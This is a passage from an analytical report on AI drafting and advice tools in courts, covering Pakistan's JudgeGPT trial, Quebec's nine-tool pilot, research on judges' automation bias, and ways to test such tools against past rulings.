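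The size of the effect is also surprising. If a fifth of the judges raised their district's output by 6.3% and their colleagues carried on as before, each trained judge must have closed nearly a third more cases that year, even though the tool was available for only about nine months. These judges sent only about five prompts a week on average, while a typical participant decided more than 25 cases a week. Such a large gain from so few prompts suggests that something else contributed, such as the training or differences between the districts. Still, a good answer can help with many similar cases, and judges who spend 16 hours a week on research and writing have time to save.

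The researchers estimate that each dollar spent on JudgeGPT saved the judicial system about 38.50 dollars, because closing the extra cases without it would have required more judges. The estimate doesn't include the harm a wrong ruling does to the person who loses.

Administrative courts with good legal databases and research staff would probably save less time with JudgeGPT than Pakistani trial courts, which have little of either. Much of the work in a disability or asylum case involves the authority's file and the hearing, and JudgeGPT doesn't have access to either. A tribunal with thousands of similar appeals and few staff, like the British immigration chamber, is more like Pakistan's courts, at least in its backlog.

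### Whether the rulings got worse

Appeals offer some evidence that the quality of rulings did not fall sharply as they became faster. In districts with more trained judges, appeals per 1,000 closed cases fell by less than 1% of the average rate, a change too small and uncertain to count as an improvement. These appeals went to other judges within the district courts, and it may take years before anyone knows how often higher courts overturn the rulings. Appeal rates can also miss errors, as in Robodebt, where few people appealed even though the authority was plainly wrong.

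The researchers also collected about 4,000 opinions that judges had submitted through the courses. A GPT model compared earlier and later opinions by the same judge. It rated the later one better in about 59% of comparisons for judges who had the tool and its course, and in 42% for judges without the tool. Two experienced Pakistani lawyers then compared a sample without knowing the model's verdict. They agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (73%). The researchers found little sign that the tool made opinions more biased about gender or religion.

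A clearer opinion may still be wrong about the facts. Someone who compares two opinions without the case files can't tell if one leaves out a medical report. The researchers also don't report how often JudgeGPT invented a source. These gaps matter more than readability for an administrative court that has to investigate the facts itself. A better test would have lawyers check a random sample of rulings against the complete files.

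In the chat logs, nearly 60% of the judges' prompts asked for information, for example about a procedure or a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had already settled the point and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge asked JudgeGPT to assess what the right decision was, produce the reasoning, or write an opinion or order with little guidance. The researchers call this "Substantive AI Delegation".

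A judge may ask for JudgeGPT's view to test her own, so these prompts don't prove that JudgeGPT decided the cases. But the judges who wrote them knew that researchers were logging their chats, and most had taken a course that stressed checking and responsible use. Judges who use a chatbot privately have no such training or monitoring. The training led judges to use JudgeGPT more for improving and summarising texts and less for open legal questions, where invented answers are more likely and harder to check.

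### Nine narrow tools in Quebec

The Superior Court of Quebec took a more restrictive approach. It hears public-law disputes as well as civil, family, commercial and criminal cases, so its work overlaps with an administrative court's. From 8 December 2025 to 16 March 2026, 22 volunteer judges, about 11% of the court, tried nine AI tools in Microsoft Teams. Each tool did one job, such as translating a passage, correcting a citation or quoting the relevant articles of the Civil Code.

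The Superior Court of Québec's *Evaluation Report Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) lists what the tools had to refuse:

- helping with the decision itself
- drafting judgments
- interpreting legal texts
- summarising long texts
- writing legal opinions

The tools also couldn't browse the web, and judges were told not to enter confidential information about pending cases. These limits rule out most of what officials in Nevada and the British immigration chamber want from the tools. The court concedes that such instructions won't stop a determined user. Six of the 19 judges who answered the final survey said they had used the tools to summarise texts or documents, though some of those may have been short.

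After two months, 17 judges answered a survey. 29% reported significant time savings and 47% moderate savings, but 65% felt that their workload had stayed the same. The judges may have spent the saved time polishing their writing, since the writing assistant accounted for 479 of the 893 sessions. Nobody measured the time saved, and a count of closed cases or hours worked would have been stronger evidence than the survey.

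The court had planned a control group but dropped it because the weekly meetings and individual support took too much effort. It withdrew the tools from six judges before the experiment ended. Only one of the six described the experience as positive, compared with all seven judges who had access throughout. Both groups had used the same tools, so these ratings partly reflect annoyance at losing them and are an unreliable basis for judging how useful the tools were.

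The court documented fewer than ten hallucinations across all sessions and tests and calls the problem marginal, but this count includes only the errors that somebody noticed. Court staff also tested the tools with 90 prepared questions and texts. The tools that searched legal texts always quoted them word for word, but the share of complete answers ranged from 80% for the bankruptcy tool to 40% for the one that searched the court's family-law handbook. The citation tool invented an author's first name. As in the Nevada tests, omissions were at least as much of a problem as invented material.

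The rules required judges to verify everything the tools produced, yet four of the 19 disagreed that the tools' answers needed significant checking before use. No judge reported that AI had influenced a decision, which is only partly reassuring because people often don't notice what has influenced them. According to the Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project Summary of Results* (2026), neither the court's leadership nor the justice ministry could read the judges' conversations with the tools. This protects the judges' independence but prevents the kind of analysis that revealed delegation in Pakistan. An outside researcher could remove the names, classify the chats and report only the totals.

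The pilot's clearest lesson for administrative courts is about who controls the tools. The Superior Court of Québec had no AI specialist of its own and needed the ministry's permission to hire one, and the tools ran in the ministry's Microsoft system. The court writes that it had to prevent the ministry's technical choices from influencing how the tools worked or what judges could see. This risk would be greater in an administrative court, where the state is a party to every case. Inspecting a tool once is also not enough. An update to the underlying language model changed the tools' behaviour so much that the court had to test all of them again and postpone the launch by several weeks.

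### How often judges follow a machine

Judges accept some AI advice and reject the rest, so to detect automation bias, a researcher has to find out whether they reject the advice that is incorrect.

People may also follow advice mainly when it confirms what they already believe, which researchers call selective adherence. Suppose software marks some benefit claims as suspicious. An official who distrusts immigrants might act on the warning when the applicant has a foreign name and dismiss the same warning about other applicants. If she follows half the warnings, her record looks like that of a careful, independent reviewer. The unfairness appears only when someone compares how she treats similar warnings about the two groups.

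Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on software that helps criminal courts predict whether defendants will reoffend or miss a hearing. Most of this research comes from the United States. They conclude that these tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and they see no evidence that judges rely on them too much.

The strongest experimental evidence comes from the first randomised trial of an AI advice tool in a working court. Imai and colleagues, and later Ben-Michael and colleagues, analysed its sample of 1,891. Judges who saw the tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but they misjudged who would reoffend about as often as judges who didn't see them. The 70% overstates the tool's influence, because judges might have made some of the same decisions without it. In a laboratory experiment by Grgić-Hlača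 and colleagues, participants who saw a machine's advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases.

Judges don't necessarily rely on a tool more as they get used to it, either. Stevenson and Doleac found that the influence of Virginia's sentencing tool declined over time. But judges' departures from its advice look a lot like selective adherence. Judges tended to be more lenient than the tool towards some defendants, depending on their age, marital status and employment, whereas their departures led to longer sentences for Black defendants. The judges may have had information about these defendants that the tool lacked, so the pattern suggests bias but doesn't prove it.

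How often a judge overrides the software is a poor measure of how well she oversees it. In a study of 62 bail judges, Angelova and colleagues found that some judges made better decisions than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, even though such an address did not predict misconduct particularly well.

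These findings don't justify much confidence about draft rulings. A risk score is a single number, and a bail judge can ignore it without any extra work. A referee in Nevada who rejects a draft has to write the ruling herself, so she has more reason to accept it. The draft also comes with a selection of the facts that matter and an account of what the witnesses supposedly said, so she has fewer clues that something is wrong. The criminal studies are a better guide to tools that give an authority or a tribunal a score, such as a fraud risk score. Even there, it may take much longer to learn whether the score was right than to learn whether a defendant came to court.

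### Whether assistance is safer than delegation

Some legal scholars argue that leaving a judge in charge of an AI assistant can be worse than openly letting AI decide, although courts and legislators usually treat the assistant as the cautious choice.

They begin with how people check software. A reviewer expects software to fail the way a person would, so she overlooks errors that no person would make. Software is most attractive for tasks people do badly, which are also the tasks where they are worst at spotting its mistakes. Reviewers also become less attentive as a system becomes more reliable, particularly if they have other work. Over the years, a judge who mostly checks drafts may lose the skill that made her checks valuable, as Briggs also fears.

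A court that lets software decide cases alone has to find a legal basis and prove that the software is good enough, but it can be less strict if it calls the same software an assistant, because the judge is supposed to catch the errors. If she doesn't, claimants get decisions from a machine that nobody would have trusted to decide alone, and the judge takes the blame.

An experiment would have to compare the errors made by software alone, by judges alone, and by judges using the software. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a benefits tribunal has software that gets 100 out of 1,000 appeals wrong. Judges who review its drafts correct 40 of these errors but also turn 10 correct drafts into wrong rulings, which leaves 70 errors. Assistance then produces fewer errors than delegation. But if the same judges would have made only 50 errors by themselves, using the software has made the tribunal's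 rulings worse, even though every judge can point to mistakes she corrected. With different numbers, delegation could produce the fewest errors.

Criminal justice studies differ on whether an algorithm alone is more accurate than a human decision-maker. In Green and Chen's laboratory experiment, people who received an algorithm's advice predicted reoffending better than people without it, but significantly worse than the algorithm alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues, however, found that the recommendations of the bail tool in the randomised trial, taken alone, produced more errors than the judges did, while assisting the judges with the tool changed very little.

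The sceptics are therefore right that assistance isn't safer in principle. The stronger claim, that it tends to be worse, has less support. It implies that judges will increasingly defer to the machine, but in Virginia the machine's influence shrank. The 98 days in Quebec were too few to test whether judges lose attention or skill. In Pakistan, some prompts handed the decision or its reasoning to the AI, which is worrying, but Mehmood and colleagues found no sign that the written opinions had deteriorated.

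A fully automated ruling can be unlawful however accurate it is. The duty of human oversight in EU law rests on the assumption that the person overseeing the system can intervene in practice. If they can't, their signature is a formality, as it may be on some Kazakh travel bans.

The scholars who make this argument propose giving software whole tasks that don't need a judge, such as transcribing a hearing or sorting documents, and having the judge do the others without a machine's draft. Quebec's pilot came close to this. Where the work can't be divided this way, the legislature or the court should decide openly whether the task belongs to a person or a machine, and ask for evidence that any promised oversight works. A tribunal could test that oversight with deliberately wrong drafts, as long as someone stops them before they reach a claimant.

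### A judges' experiment repeated with a machine

Researchers can also test a language model on its own by giving it a case that judges have already decided. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment in which 31 American federal judges had ruled on a simulated appeal.

The two-by-two factorial design is more informative than simply comparing the judges' rulings with the model's. The researchers change two features of the case independently, which gives four versions of it. Because everything else stays the same, they can see which feature changes the ruling. In an administrative case, they could vary whether a precedent supports the claimant, which should affect the ruling, and whether she comes across as likeable, which should not. If likeability influences the judges but not the model, they will disagree in some cases, and the disagreement will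 count in the model's favour. But the model is wrong if it ignores personal hardship when the law gives weight to it.

The experiment is weak evidence of how a machine would perform in a tribunal. A simulated appeal gives the model a tidy set of facts, while an asylum judge may have to ask why two dates differ or notice that a letter is missing. A single case, even in many versions, also can't show how often a model would make mistakes across thousands of benefit claims. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, so its mistakes are a poor guide to those of current ones. The method is still useful, and a tribunal could apply it to its own cases each time it changes models.

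### Why matching past rulings proves little

A developer might instead report that its software reaches the same result as the judges in 90% of past cases. This figure measures accuracy only to the extent that the judges decided those cases correctly.

The problem is clearest in asylum cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies that found extreme differences between judges even though the courts had assigned the cases at random. Suppose one judge would grant 80 of 100 claims and her colleague only 20 of the same 100. They would disagree on at least 60 claims, and if each claim has one right answer, one of the two rulings on each of those 60 is wrong. At least 60 of the 200 rulings would then be wrong, so software that perfectly reproduced both judges' rulings would be wrong at least 30% of the time.

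Software that learns from many judges can do better than the average judge if their mistakes are random, because random mistakes don't form a pattern it can learn. Kleinberg and colleagues found something like this when they trained a model to imitate American judges' bail decisions. In simulations, the model's decisions reduced crime more than the judges' own. But imitation can't remove a mistake that most judges share. A model trained on the Australian welfare department's decisions before late 2019 would have learned to average people's incomes, and it would have agreed with the department almost every time.

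Judges may also give reasons that don't explain their rulings. According to studies in the same review, American judges who said they weighed many factors when setting bail in fact relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. If administrative judges similarly rely on the authority's view, software can predict their rulings very well by predicting that the authority will win. Its accuracy would then seem like a reason to trust it, but following its predictions would turn the state's advantage into a rule.

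Bail decisions can be checked against at least one benchmark outside the courtroom, namely whether released defendants return to court. But nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Asylum decisions have the same problem, because a court can't learn what would have happened to someone it allowed to stay if it had sent them home. It also rarely learns what happened to the people it did send home. For a discretionary permit, there may be no single right answer to compare the decision with.

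Software is easier to test on bound decisions, because experts can work out the correct amount of a benefit from the law and complete records. For other cases, several experienced judges could decide the same files independently. The developer could then test the software on the files where the judges agree and report separately how it decides the files where they disagree. Reviewers should also read the reasons the software gives, since a claimant can only appeal against the reasons she receives.

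### Whether claimants would accept it

The pilots in Pakistan and Quebec measured acceptance of AI among judges, but not among the people whose cases they decided. In Quebec, 84% of the judges surveyed thought AI was compatible with their role if there were clear rules. In Pakistan, access to the tool raised judges' support for AI by about 0.2 points on a four-point scale, from an already high 3.5. All of these judges had volunteered and stood to gain an easier working day. A claimant who fears losing her housing benefit has different interests.

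Studies in several fields suggest that most people want a human to stay involved when AI makes decisions. Some people may even accept more errors in return for having a person to hold responsible. But this preference may rest on a belief that the person checks the machine's work. If so, the public's approval of "human oversight" does not extend to a tribunal whose judges sign most drafts within a minute.

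People may also object less to the machine itself than to losing a hearing or written reasons. At a hearing, a claimant can explain why she missed a deadline, correct a misunderstanding and see whether the judge listens. Written reasons let her check the decision and choose whether to appeal. But an automated decision could come with good reasons and a later hearing, while a human judge might decide without a hearing and give only two sentences of reasons. Comparing "AI" with "a judge" without specifying these conditions therefore mixes the question of who decides with questions about hearings and reasons.

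A tribunal could use realistic but invented benefit cases to test how the type of decision-maker, a hearing and specific reasons each affect people's views of a procedure. It would randomly vary whether participants were told that a judge, a machine, or a judge using a machine's draft had decided, whether there had been a hearing, and whether the decision gave specific reasons. Half would win and half would lose, because people tend to think better of a procedure when they win. The most useful answers would come from the losers, especially those who first approved of the judge using a draft and then learned that he had spent three minutes on it.
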